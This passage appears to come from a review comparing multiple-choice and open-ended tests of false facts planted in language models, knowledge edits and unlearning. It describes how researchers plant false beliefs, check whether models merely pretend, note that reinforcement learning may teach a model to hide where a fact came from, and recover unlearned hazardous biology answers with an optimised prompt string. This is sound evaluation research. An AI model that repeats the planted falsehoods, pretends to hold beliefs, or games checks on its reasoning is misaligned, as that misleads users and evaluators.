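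### Tests of belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for such questions. They planted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and added a class of subtle falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. They compared training on synthetic documents with the weight-editing method AlphaEdit and with a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written for each fact.

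Slocum and colleagues' first group of tests measured generality, meaning whether a model uses the planted fact when the question doesn't mention it. For the planted fact that cakes bake at 450°F, for instance, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or describe safety rules for a commercial bakery. They also asked for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Both the trained and the prompted models used the planted facts in these tasks, though they used the egregious ones less reliably. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison may put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it works on short statements and the researchers had to break descriptions of several paragraphs into single-sentence edits.

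A prompted model can therefore pass the tests of generality. The second group of tests, which measured robustness, distinguished it from the trained model. In one test, the system prompt said that the model's recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the planted fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. The models trained on documents usually kept giving the planted answers, except for some of the egregious facts, while the prompted models often stopped giving them.

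Slocum and colleagues also repeated the pretending test. Their pretending model did well on the open-ended questions and on MCQ Distinguish, but its scores fell sharply when they told it to scrutinise its answers. They take this as evidence that the trained models are not merely pretending. However, the earlier replication combined its instruction to pretend with a similar warning, and its model still scored at or near 100%. The outcome may depend on the exact wording, since the model receives two conflicting instructions and has to follow one.

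Another of their experiments is perhaps better evidence that the models are not merely pretending. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false fact was true. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model no longer gave the planted answer. But when they trained models on documents with a plain warning that the contents were false, the models still adopted the more plausible facts. The effect of training a model to pretend thus seems to depend on the instruction, at least in conversations, whereas the effect of training on ordinary documents carries over to plain questions.

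Longer reasoning hardly changed the share of planted answers. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and had it produce up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model switched between versions of the fact in at most 10% of its chains of reasoning. This may reflect how developers train models to reason more than how firmly the facts were planted, because current training gives models little practice in questioning their own knowledge.

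The third group of tests used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether a statement is true. The researchers trained the probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the planted facts. For both the trained and the prompted models, it usually classified the planted answer as true and the old answer as false. The prompted models abandoned the same facts under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence that a model holds a fact more deeply than its answers show.

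In a harder test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods. It failed on all the false events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five before it, which suggests that the model represented the events it missed much like facts it had learned normally.

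Even when the probe detects a planted fact, the model may still treat that fact as true, because the probe may have detected only traces of the synthetic documents' style. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text. They planted true facts as well as false ones partly to prevent the probe from detecting planted facts by their style.

In one side experiment, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Using more prompts had little effect on scores for direct questions but greatly improved scores on the tests of generality. Two models could therefore get the same scores on multiple-choice and open-ended questions about a fact and still differ in how broadly they apply it.

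In the other, they looked for a way to predict which facts would be hard to plant. Asking the untrained model to rate a claim's plausibility worked rather poorly. The probability that the model gave the false option in MCQ Distinguish was a better predictor, with an r² of nearly 0.6 for most of the measures, so it accounted for more than half of the variation between facts. A forced-choice probe can therefore help estimate, before an edit, how strongly the old answer will compete with the new one.

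### False facts placed in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would treat any fact placed between special tags in its prompt as its own knowledge. They changed the criterion for success by counting a reply as a failure if the model cited the tags or the prompt as its source, in its answer or its reasoning, even when the answer was consistent with the fact.

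They trained Qwen3-8B on documents describing up to 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tags, and tested it on facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the original model met their standard only 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model scored low partly because, when it went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. It would have scored much higher on a test of the answers alone.

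The effect was weaker when a question assumed the true version of a fact or when a user pushed back. In both cases, the model gave up the planted fact more often than models trained on documents about a single fact did. It also did worse on events after the knowledge cutoff, which it tended to attribute to the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity while it answered. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false fact from the tags, but in the trained model they were about as weak as for true facts. This is some evidence that the trained model was not pretending, since a model that repeats a claim while treating it as false would probably show these words more strongly.

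They found that training on documents about a single false fact had a side effect: the models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a fictional river. The model trained on many tagged facts kept most of this ability. On a yes-or-no test, a model with this weakness might accept a planted fact partly because it has become more likely to accept invented things in general. Including invented facts that were never planted would show how much this tendency contributes to its score.

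Finally, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired replies, to discourage the model from mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, and on some tests the model matched models trained on a single fact. But the reward was based on almost the same standard as the test. The model could have earned the reward by learning to leave out the source while still treating the fact as an instruction, and they warn that this makes the higher scores harder to trust.

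## Comparisons on language models with edited facts

In the planted-fact experiments, models could often pick the planted fact on a multiple-choice test before they could produce it in answer to an open-ended question, and they could still pick it after they could no longer produce it. Experiments with purpose-built editing methods have found the opposite in some cases: the model gives the new answer to an open-ended question but picks the old answer when both are listed as options.

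### A thousand edits tested in both formats

Gu and colleagues tested edits to 1,000 facts from ZsRE with open-ended questions and with forced-choice probes. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they repeated some on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The edits accumulated in a single model. They compared three editing methods:

- AlphaEdit restricts each weight change to directions that should leave the model's other knowledge alone.
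- RLEdit treats each weight change as an action and uses rewards to learn which changes work.
- UltraEdit turns an edit instruction directly into a weight change, without training an editor first.

One question is who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The old answer is "Aubert" and the new, correct answer is "John Russell Hind". The probe lists Aubert as option A, Hind as option B and, in one version, "I am uncertain / not sure" as option C. The model has to reply with a letter.

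Some of the old answers were probably guesses. The researchers kept an old answer as a "firm belief" if the unedited model repeated it after being given supporting passages that the model itself had written. This test is easy to pass because the model only has to repeat a name from the passages. In the passage about 14 Irene, the model described a radioactive isotope and credited Aubert with discovering it, so it had clearly not learned what 14 Irene is.

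The table shows the results for Llama. In both open-ended tests, the model wrote its answer by free decoding.

| Model | Writes the new answer (exact match) | Writes the new answer (model judge) | Picks the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit did about equally well in both formats. A model edited with RLEdit wrote the new answer far more often than it picked it. If both scores cover the same facts, it wrote the new answer but did not pick it for at least 30.6% of them (72.5 − 41.9). For UltraEdit the minimum is 21.2%. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and conclude that the edited model imitates the new answer without overwriting what it had stored before.

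The size of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended results depends on which open-ended score is used. The paper's main chart uses an average of three scores, one of which uses teacher forcing. That average is 75.0% for RLEdit, which gives a gap of 31 points. With the judge's score, the gap is 17 points.

The editors were less successful on Qwen, even at open-ended questions. AlphaEdit scored 64.0% by exact match, RLEdit 42.9% and UltraEdit 23.3%, compared with 13.2% for the unedited model.

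### Problems in the multiple-choice results

In the templates that Gu and colleagues print, the old answer is always A and the new one is always B. They tested the opposite order only on the unedited Llama model, where order made little difference. That model picked the new answer 40.7% of the time when it came first and 38.4% when it came second. However, an edit can change a model's letter preferences, and a shift towards A would lower the score for the new answer even if the model had retained the edit. Repeating the probe on the edited models with the options reversed would show whether this happened.

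The researchers also don't state whether the picks in the table come from the two-option or three-option version. The unedited model's 33.7% is closer to its two-option results in the order test than to its three-option results (50.0% and 51.3%), which suggests two options. But a chart of the same editing rounds includes switches to "uncertain", which only the three-option version allows. If there were two options, guessing would give 50%, and RLEdit's 41.9% would mean the model still preferred the old answer for most facts.

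The unedited model picked the new answer more often when "uncertain" was also listed. The order of the answers can't explain this, because the rise occurred with either answer first. One possible cause is the added sentence that permits the model to decline. Another is that the researchers left the "uncertain" picks out of the total. For example, the model might pick the new answer 40 times out of 100 and the old one 60 times. If 20 of the old picks move to "uncertain" and the share is calculated from the remaining 80, the new answer's share rises from 40% to 50%, although it still has only 40 picks. Old answers that were only guesses would be most likely to move.

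The two versions may also explain why the paper's text contradicts its table. Gu and colleagues write that the model picked the new answer less often after editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit than before, but the table shows higher rates for both. The text and the table could both be correct if the text describes the three-option version, where the unedited model's rate is about 50%. In the table, UltraEdit's rate is only 3.6 points above the unedited model's. The standard error of that difference would be about 2 points for two independent samples of 1,000, so the difference may be due to chance. RLEdit's 8.2-point difference is less likely to be due to chance.

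A more serious doubt comes from the appendix, which restricts any experiment that doesn't separate two groups of facts to "Surface Failure" cases. The paper defines these as facts that the model could not write but did pick. Under that definition, every score in the last column would be 100%, so the remark must be a mistake or a looser use of the term. If the researchers meant all the facts that the model failed to write, the columns would describe different facts, and the gap between them would no longer be evidence of surface compliance.

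### Other explanations for the gap

Editing might have damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, as some methods do. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, made 1,000 edits to the same Llama model with EMMET, a successor to MEMIT. The edited model wrote the new answer 94.2% of the time, but its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 66.9% to 15.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It would probably have failed a multiple-choice test on any subject. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the model still scored 63.4% on MMLU.

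Damage on that scale can't explain the results for RLEdit and UltraEdit. When Gu and colleagues put passages supporting the new answer in the prompt, the two edited models picked that answer 89.1% and 88.9% of the time. When the passages supported the old answer, they picked the new one 15.9% and 14.5% of the time. The unedited model behaved almost identically (88.5% and 14.0%), so all three could still match an answer to its letter. Gu and colleagues also report that AlphaEdit harmed general abilities the most as edits accumulated, yet it had the best multiple-choice results. However, their charts of general ability start at 4,000 edits, so they don't show how damaged the models were after 1,000. Milder damage could also have made it harder to connect a letter with a remembered answer than with one in a passage.

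A more likely explanation is that including the old answer among the options prompts the model to choose it. Park and colleagues put a short sentence before an unfinished statement and checked whether edited models still completed the statement with the new answer. For an edit that changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, for example, the sentence might mention that he started playing basketball in high school. With MEMIT, Llama's success rate was 90.9% without such a sentence but 46.4% when the sentence contained the old answer. Words merely related to the old answer reduced it to 72.7%. A sentence containing the new answer also raised the unedited model's success rate, from 1.3% to 40.1%.

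A probe that lists the old answer always reminds the model of it, and the templates of Gu and colleagues list it first. The reminder also comes in the user's turn, where Park and colleagues found related words more distracting than in text that the model was continuing. With words related to the old answer, MEMIT's success rate fell from 86.5% to 73.9%, measured over shorter replies.

The probabilities of the answer texts support this explanation. Gu and colleagues calculated a likelihood margin, which compares the two answers without showing the model a list:

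margin = log P(new answer | question) − log P(old answer | question).

After RLEdit, the average margin was 8.17, which with natural logarithms makes the new answer typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. The average was 2.95 for UltraEdit, or about 19 times, and 14.40 for AlphaEdit. A few very large margins could inflate these averages. Still, RLEdit seems to have made the new answer much more probable than the old one for many facts, yet the model returned to the old answer when it saw both and had to reply with a letter. Gu and colleagues take this as proof that shifts in probability don't guarantee a real change in memory. It could equally mean that the edit was real but depended on the form of the question.

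The location of the edits may matter too. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. An early edit could change the information about 14 Irene that later layers receive, whether the model is about to write a name or a letter, while a later edit might mostly affect the name itself. This is speculative, because the methods differ in many other ways, but a tester could check it by applying the same editor to different layers.

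Surface compliance is therefore a reasonable name for what two of the three editors produced, provided that the scores cover the same facts. It does not follow that the edits left the model's memory essentially unchanged. If a model picks Aubert after reading his name, the old answer can still override the new one, which matters to anyone relying on the edit, but the model may still have stored the new answer.

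### Supporting and conflicting passages

Gu and colleagues also tested how passages in the prompt affect a model's choice. Some passages supported the old answer, some the new one, and some a third answer that was not among the options. For 14 Irene, the third answer was another astronomer, Karl Ludwig Harding. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a description of a country house in Scotland. The table shows how often each model picked the new answer.

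| Model | No passage | Irrelevant | Supports new answer | Supports old answer | Supports third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7% | 17.6% | 88.5% | 14.0% | 31.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 69.4% | 93.5% | 5.9% | 53.6% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 21.9% | 89.1% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 20.0% | 88.9% | 14.5% | 30.1% |

AlphaEdit had done well in both formats, but its success fell almost to zero when the prompt included passages supporting the old answer. However, the prompt also included an instruction to use "the given information" as well as the model's own knowledge, and the unedited model followed the passages too. Many users want a model to follow a document in its prompt, so this drop is weak evidence that the edit was shallow.

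Adding an irrelevant passage, such as text about a Scottish house for a question about who discovered an asteroid, roughly halved the share of new answers for every model except AlphaEdit. The unedited model's share fell by 16 points, twice RLEdit's lead over it without a passage. Gu and colleagues conclude that successful edits make a model more resistant to noise. The results also suggest that, without a successful edit, the choice between the two answers is easily disturbed and is a poor measure of what the model retains.

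The paper calls the effect of the third answer "cognitive deadlock", because the models more often chose "uncertain" when that option was available. But the passage contradicted both named options, so "uncertain" was arguably the best reply.

They also report that passages supporting the new answer had a larger effect on edited models than on the unedited one. This result comes only from facts for which a model had written the new answer but failed to pick it. Choosing facts this way ensures a low starting point, which leaves more room for improvement. In the table, the share of new answers rose most for the unedited model, by 55 points, compared with 52 for UltraEdit, 47 for RLEdit and 14 for AlphaEdit.

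### Editing the same facts again

The third answers also served as the targets of a second round of edits. After the model had learned that Hind discovered 14 Irene, the researchers edited it again to change its answer to Harding, and then back to Hind in a third round. The table shows how often the model picked the answer that the latest round was meant to teach.

| Editor | Round 1 (true answer) | Round 2 (false answer) | Round 3 (true answer again) |
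|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

Gu and colleagues infer that conflicting edits leave a residue that makes later ones less effective. AlphaEdit's loss of 23 points between the first and third rounds and RLEdit's drop below the unedited model's 33.7% fit this view. UltraEdit's loss of 3 points is small enough to be chance. By the third round, each model had also received three times as many edits as in the first, and that many edits could have the same effect even without conflicts. Comparing these models with one whose extra edits changed unrelated facts would separate the two causes.

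The low scores in the second round are hard to interpret without knowing how often the unedited model would pick the false answers. The template also offers only two names, the unedited model's original answer and the current target. If the researchers followed it, the options in the second round were Aubert and Harding, so a model that still held Hind from the first round could not have chosen it.

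Gu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to measure the second and third rounds, so surface compliance could have grown or shrunk without their noticing. The format is attractive because it is fast. They report that the probe took 0.88 minutes, compared with 1.82 minutes for exact match under free decoding and an estimated 651 minutes for a model judge assessing replies one at a time.

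### Comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers

Many studies of editing have used a forced choice without calling it one. They count an edit as successful if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one:

P(new answer | question) > P(old answer | question).

This is text scoring with two options that don't appear in the prompt, so it avoids letter bias and doesn't cue either answer. But it ignores every other possible answer, so an edit can count as a success even if the model would never write the new answer. The measure is still in use; for example, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) applies it to 100 edits of GPT-J.

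Park and colleagues compared this measure with a strict open-ended test. The model could write up to 50 tokens, and its reply had to contain the new answer without mentioning the old one. The table shows their results after 1,000 edits. IKE is an editing method that puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Method and test | New answer more probable than old | Writes only the new answer |
|---|---|---|
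| MEND, CounterFact, Llama | 51.5% | 1.8% |
| IKE, CounterFact, Llama | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| EMMET, ZsRE, Llama | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| EMMET, ZsRE, Mistral | 49.9% | 0.0% |

MEND's probability scores were all close to the 50% expected by chance: 51.5% for the edited facts, 49.3% for paraphrased questions and 50.1% for unrelated facts. In the open-ended test, the edited model got only 1.3% of the unrelated facts right, compared with 48.1% for the unedited model. The 51.5% could easily be mistaken for partial success, but the edits had apparently damaged the model so badly that it no longer held either of the two answers being compared.

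With IKE, by contrast, the model still got 37.7% of the unrelated facts right in the open-ended test, so it had not collapsed. IKE's prompt moved the model towards the new answer, but the replies almost never met the strict rule.

That rule can be unfair. After an edit that changed the mother tongue of the French actor Jalil Lespert to Dutch, one model answered Dutch and then added that he had a good understanding of French. Park and colleagues count this as a failure because the old answer appears. The rule rightly rejects replies that retract the new answer, but it also rejects harmless mentions of the old one, so some of the difference between the columns comes from strict grading. Strict grading can't be the main reason for MEND's low score, because the edited model also got unrelated facts wrong, which extra mentions of the old answer wouldn't explain.

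### True-or-false questions and negation

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models would treat the new answer as true as well as generate it. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, including one that changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then asked the models whether it was true or false that her mother tongue was English, and had them complete the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". A correctly edited model should not answer "English".

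The table shows the results for AlphaEdit on Llama. The last two columns show how often the model gave the new answer after "not", where a high score is bad.

| Dataset | Writes the new answer | Calls the new statement true | Writes it after "not" | Finds it more probable than the old answer after "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 94.6% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 70.9% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
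| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 65.8% | 4.2% | 78.2% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 33.5% | 53.4% | 92.8% |

On three of the four datasets, the model wrote the new answer more often than it accepted it. Qwen showed a larger gap on ZsRE, where it wrote 82.4% of the new answers and accepted 47.3%. This is the opposite of the planted-fact experiments, where models still accepted old answers they no longer wrote.

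But the acceptance scores are flawed. Liu and colleagues left out facts for which the model answered "true" both before and after the edit, but kept those for which it switched from "true" to "false". This removes likely successes and retains failures. They also didn't ask about a third language, so a model that called everything true would score 100%. Editing with EMMET may have had this effect on Qwen, which then wrote only 38.2% of the new answers on MQuAKE but accepted 74.1%, while the other methods' acceptance rates were all below 20%.

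Liu and colleagues describe the negation results as a complete collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets, but this isn't true of Wiki-Counterfact by exact match, where the model wrote the new answer after "not" only 4.2% of the time. The probability comparison gives 78.2% for the same edits. The model evidently wrote something else in most cases, which the comparison misses because it includes only the old and new answers. The tables also give no scores for unedited models, which might complete "is not" with a common language anyway.

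Their most convincing result comes from negating the edited fact. They edited the model to say, for example, that Darrieux's mother tongue was *not* English, and then asked what it was. With AlphaEdit on Multi-CounterFact, the model gave the negated answer 83.0% of the time. The edit seems to have linked the name with the word "English", largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. An open-ended question that repeats the wording of the edit can't distinguish such a link from knowledge of the fact.

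### Edits after further fine-tuning

An edit that passes its first test may still disappear when a developer trains the model for something else. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this with unfinished sentences and no answer options. They counted a fact as retained if the model's first meaningful token, ignoring words such as "the", matched the target.

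Researchers edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared them with 100 facts the model had learned in its original training. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, other factual statements, classifying film reviews or following instructions, after removing text that shared key words with the tested facts. Editing reduced retention of the original facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed during fine-tuning. Retention of the edited facts generally fell more during fine-tuning. A smaller experiment on Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

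The model's confidence immediately after an edit did not predict whether the fact would last. The new answers started with an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the original facts. In one example, the unedited model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 was Microsoft, at 26%. A ROME edit changed this to Apple, at 99%. After two passes through the web text, the most probable answers were Intel (25%), Nokia (15%) and Google (8%).

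Comparing the probabilities of Apple and Microsoft would have missed this change. The open-ended test shows that the edit was lost, but little about what happened to the old answer. Wen and Zhang take the low probability of old answers as a sign that ROME erases them well. The results of Gu and colleagues suggest caution, since a model may choose an old answer from a list even if it doesn't write that answer in an open-ended test. Offering the model a choice of Microsoft, Apple and a third company, such as Sony, would test this.

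Cheng and colleagues, who reported the edit about *Savdhaan India*, also found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) that edits generally faded more in smaller models and when fine-tuning changed all the weights. Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted longer when fine-tuning avoided the edited layer, and that training only the layers after the fortieth of 48 preserved edited facts as well as original ones. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that edits were removed more effectively by training either only the unedited layers or only the edited ones.

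## Comparisons on language models that have unlearned facts

A low score on a test of unlearning counts as a success, but a model can score low without having lost the fact. It might favor a false answer that it learned later, refuse to reply, or no longer be able to write sensible text. Testing a model with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions can sometimes distinguish these cases, though researchers who have done so disagree about which format makes a model appear to have forgotten more.

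### Removing a fact and hiding it

Sun and colleagues tested their distinction between removal and obfuscation on ten people who have Wikipedia articles. They unlearned two people at a time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over the five pairs. They compared three methods:

- NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the old answers as examples to avoid and lowers their probability.
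- WHP+ hides the facts. A second model writes passages about other people, the researchers replace those people's names with the target's name, and the model trains on the result.
- DF-MCQ, their own method, uses 300 to 400 machine-written multiple-choice questions about each person. The model trains to give every option letter the same probability, so the method doesn't need to know the right answers. On questions about 100 other celebrities, the model trains to keep its original probabilities.

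They then asked open-ended questions and 238 five-option multiple-choice questions about the facts to be forgotten. After the open-ended test, they dropped NPO because it had damaged the model's answers about other people.

| Measure | Original model | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended: overlap with the true answer (ROUGE-L recall) | 53.0% | 21.0% | 10.7% |
| Open-ended: refuses to answer | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
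| Multiple choice: picks the true answer (chance is 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Multiple choice: entropy (maximum is 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Multiple choice: probability of the decoy | 3% | 29% | 20% |

The WHP+ results mostly fit the idea of hiding. The model answered New York City when asked where the Florentine writer Benedetto Varchi was born, yet across the multiple-choice questions it picked the true answer nearly twice as often as chance. Accuracy varied widely, however. For one pair of people, it fell from 100% to 18%, so hiding worked as well as removal on this test. For another, it rose from 49% to 72%. The false passages also affected facts the model was supposed to keep. For example, it placed the German village of Rantzau in the state of New York.

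Another side effect appeared on yes-or-no questions, where the WHP+ model answered yes whether the proposed answer about a target was true or false. Its 100% score on the true ones is therefore little evidence that it retained the facts. Across runs with different training settings, models whose open-ended answers had moved further from the truth also tended to answer yes more often (correlation 0.84).

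### Training on multiple-choice questions and testing on them

DF-MCQ trains a model to spread its probability evenly over the option letters, and the multiple-choice test measures how evenly it does so. The test questions came from a different source but were about the same people and had the same format. A model that had learned only to give every letter equal probability whenever a question named Wilhelm Wattenbach would reach the maximum entropy even if it still had every fact about him.

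The open-ended result partly addresses this worry. The unlearning questions had trained the model to even out the probabilities of the answer letters, not to refuse, so its refusal rate of 92.72% on open-ended questions means that the effect spread beyond multiple choice. The rate was 88.17% on Qwen2.5-7B, which needed more trainable parameters to reach it. Sun and colleagues argue that evening out the letter probabilities evens out nearly all of the model's output on a multiple-choice question, and that the easiest way to do this is to drop the knowledge.

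But the refusals are not fully independent evidence, because the researchers had in effect selected for refusal before they measured it. At the end of each round of training, they asked the model for a passage about the target person and adjusted the learning rate so that it would reply that it had no information. A model can also refuse to answer while it still retains the fact.

The yes-or-no questions give a slight hint of remaining knowledge. When the prompt required a yes or a no, the DF-MCQ model accepted 78% of the true answers, 58% of the decoys and 66% of the unused false answers. A model with no information should accept all three at similar rates, apart from the effect of clues such as a German-sounding name. But the test included only 23 questions with true answers, so the difference could be chance.

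Some of the drop in multiple-choice accuracy may also come from damage to the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. On related questions that the model should still have been able to answer, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.2%, while the open-ended score did not fall.

Sun and colleagues don't think there is a sharp boundary between hiding a fact and removing it. They argue that, given enough different false stories, dropping the true answer would be easier for a model than memorising all the alternatives.

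### Twelve methods scored in both formats

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; conference presentation due in February) compared twelve unlearning methods on the biology questions in WMDP. The aim was to remove a whole area of hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, not just facts about a few people.

For the open-ended test, a classifier judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The score is the share of replies that did. Two other graders, one of them a language model, produced much the same pattern. The table shows eight of the twelve methods.

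| How the method works | Method | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | Original model | 70% |
| Lowers the probability of the original text | NPO | 2% |
| | SimNPO | 0% |
| Scrambles the model's internal activity on the topic | RMU | 16% |
| | RMU+LAT | 21% |
| | TAR | 0% |
| Trains the model to refuse | ELM | 38% |
| | DPO | 24% |
| | IDK+AP | 7% |

Some methods rank differently in the two formats, most clearly NPO and RMU, which Fan and colleagues also tested on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Lower scores mean more forgetting in the first two rows, and higher scores are better in the third.

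| Measure | Llama, NPO | Llama, RMU | Qwen, NPO | Qwen, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice (chance is 25%) | 28% | 27% | 36% | 32% |
| Hazardous biology, open-ended | 2% | 16% | 28% | 34% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 46% | 60% | 72% | 76% |

Models seem to forget slightly more after RMU than after NPO when tested by multiple choice, but more after NPO when tested with open-ended questions. This is because NPO had badly damaged the models' writing. On school mathematics problems that require a written solution, the Qwen model scored 90% after RMU and 0% after NPO, although its MMLU scores were similar after both.

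The same multiple-choice result can hide differences between unlearning methods. In one printed example, the Llama model picked D after either NPO or RMU on a question about a risk of obtaining virus particles, where the correct option is B. When the models had to write an answer, the NPO version repeated the string "@nate" and the RMU version produced a vague, ungrammatical sentence. On WMDP questions, NPO had pushed the scores of all four letters down to similar low values, so the choice of D meant little. RMU had kept the scores closer to their original levels but changed their order.

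Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple choice often overstates the success of unlearning. Their results suggest that open-ended questions can overstate it too, because meaningless text never implies the correct answer and is therefore scored as perfect forgetting. After unlearning with TAR, the model scored 0% on the open-ended test, but its other written answers had also become worse. A low open-ended score is good evidence of forgetting only if the model can still write about other subjects.

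Methods that train the model to refuse had the worst multiple-choice results, but their open-ended scores ranged from 7% to 38%. According to the study's text, DPO was the best of these methods on open-ended questions, but in its table IDK+AP has the lowest, and therefore best, score.

The open-ended test may still have listed the answer options in its prompt, since the original model's written reply in the printed example begins with "B." If so, the two tests compare picking a letter with writing out an answer, and the model could see the correct answer in both cases.

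### Chance-level accuracy and the retrained model

A model can thus score at chance level because it has lost the fact, has learned to treat all answer letters alike, or no longer responds sensibly. Fan and colleagues also found that apparently lost knowledge could return without any new information about it. In a separate test of forgetting the contents of books, an NPO model's score on the forgotten material rose from 2.1 at full precision to 30.3 when they stored its weights at much lower precision.

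The best reference is a model trained from scratch on the same data without the facts in question. Feng and colleagues call this the retain model. Its score shows how well a model can do on the test's particular questions without knowing those facts. That score may be above chance, as it was for the filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues.

Suppose a model retrained without the facts picks the old answer on 45 of 100 three-option questions. An unlearned model that also scores 45% may have lost everything it was meant to, even though its score is well above chance. One that scores 33%, or chance, behaves less like a model that never learned the facts, although it looks better by the usual standard. One that scores 5% is avoiding the old answers, and a user could recover many of them by noting which options it avoids. Two models with the same score might still pick the old answer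 on different questions, so a tester should also compare their probabilities on each question.

A retrained model would also help with open-ended questions. Sun and colleagues assume that a well-behaved model refuses when it has no answer, but a model that never learned the fact might guess a likely German town instead. A 93% refusal rate could then be higher than such a model's rate.

A reference model that never learned the facts is most practical when the facts are invented, because researchers can train one copy of a small model on them and another copy without them. In their main results, Sun, Fan and their colleagues used the original model as the baseline. That comparison shows how much the model has changed, but not how close it is to a model that never learned the facts.

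### When letter scoring and text scoring disagree

Feng and colleagues found that, after further training, their unlearned models regained roughly their original accuracy on WMDP biology questions when scored by answer letter, but not when the same questions were scored by answer text. The difference was especially clear when the unlearning method was NPO. A tester using letters would conclude that the knowledge had remained in the model, while a tester using answer texts would find little sign of it.

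They found a similar gap when they put an optimised string of text before each question. Accuracy was 53.9% when they read the model's choice from the letters and 26.3% when they checked its written answers.

The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the string could in principle have supplied the answers itself. It had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold at most roughly 1,500 bits. Specifying the right letter for 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes around 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues also showed that such a string can raise scores on a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. They optimised one on a small Llama model that had memorised the test, then used it with the ordinary version of that model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

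In a third experiment, they measured how often a short added prompt was enough to obtain the right answer, using three definitions of an answer:

- When the correct letter only had to beat the other three letters, RMU and NPO both reduced the success rate slightly.
- When the correct letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both methods reduced it a great deal.
- When the model had to write the answer text, RMU generally reduced the success rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

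NPO could therefore look mildly effective, very effective or counterproductive, depending on the test format. The gap between the first two results suggests that unlearning lowered the total probability of the answer letters but left much of their ranking unchanged. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format and argue that a model has not truly unlearned a fact if it can still produce that fact in any of them.

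### How the training format affects the result

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested whether unlearning in one format carries over to others. They chose 200 famous people and measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, rather than its accuracy. One format asked for the answer one character at a time, so the model had to use different tokens from those in the training text. The table shows the relative fall in probability for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

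| Method | Training material | Simple question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Questions with refusals | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| DPO | Questions with refusals preferred | 48.9% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Gradient ascent | Plain text | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| NPO | Plain text | 46.8% | 53.4% | 19.6% | 17.3% |

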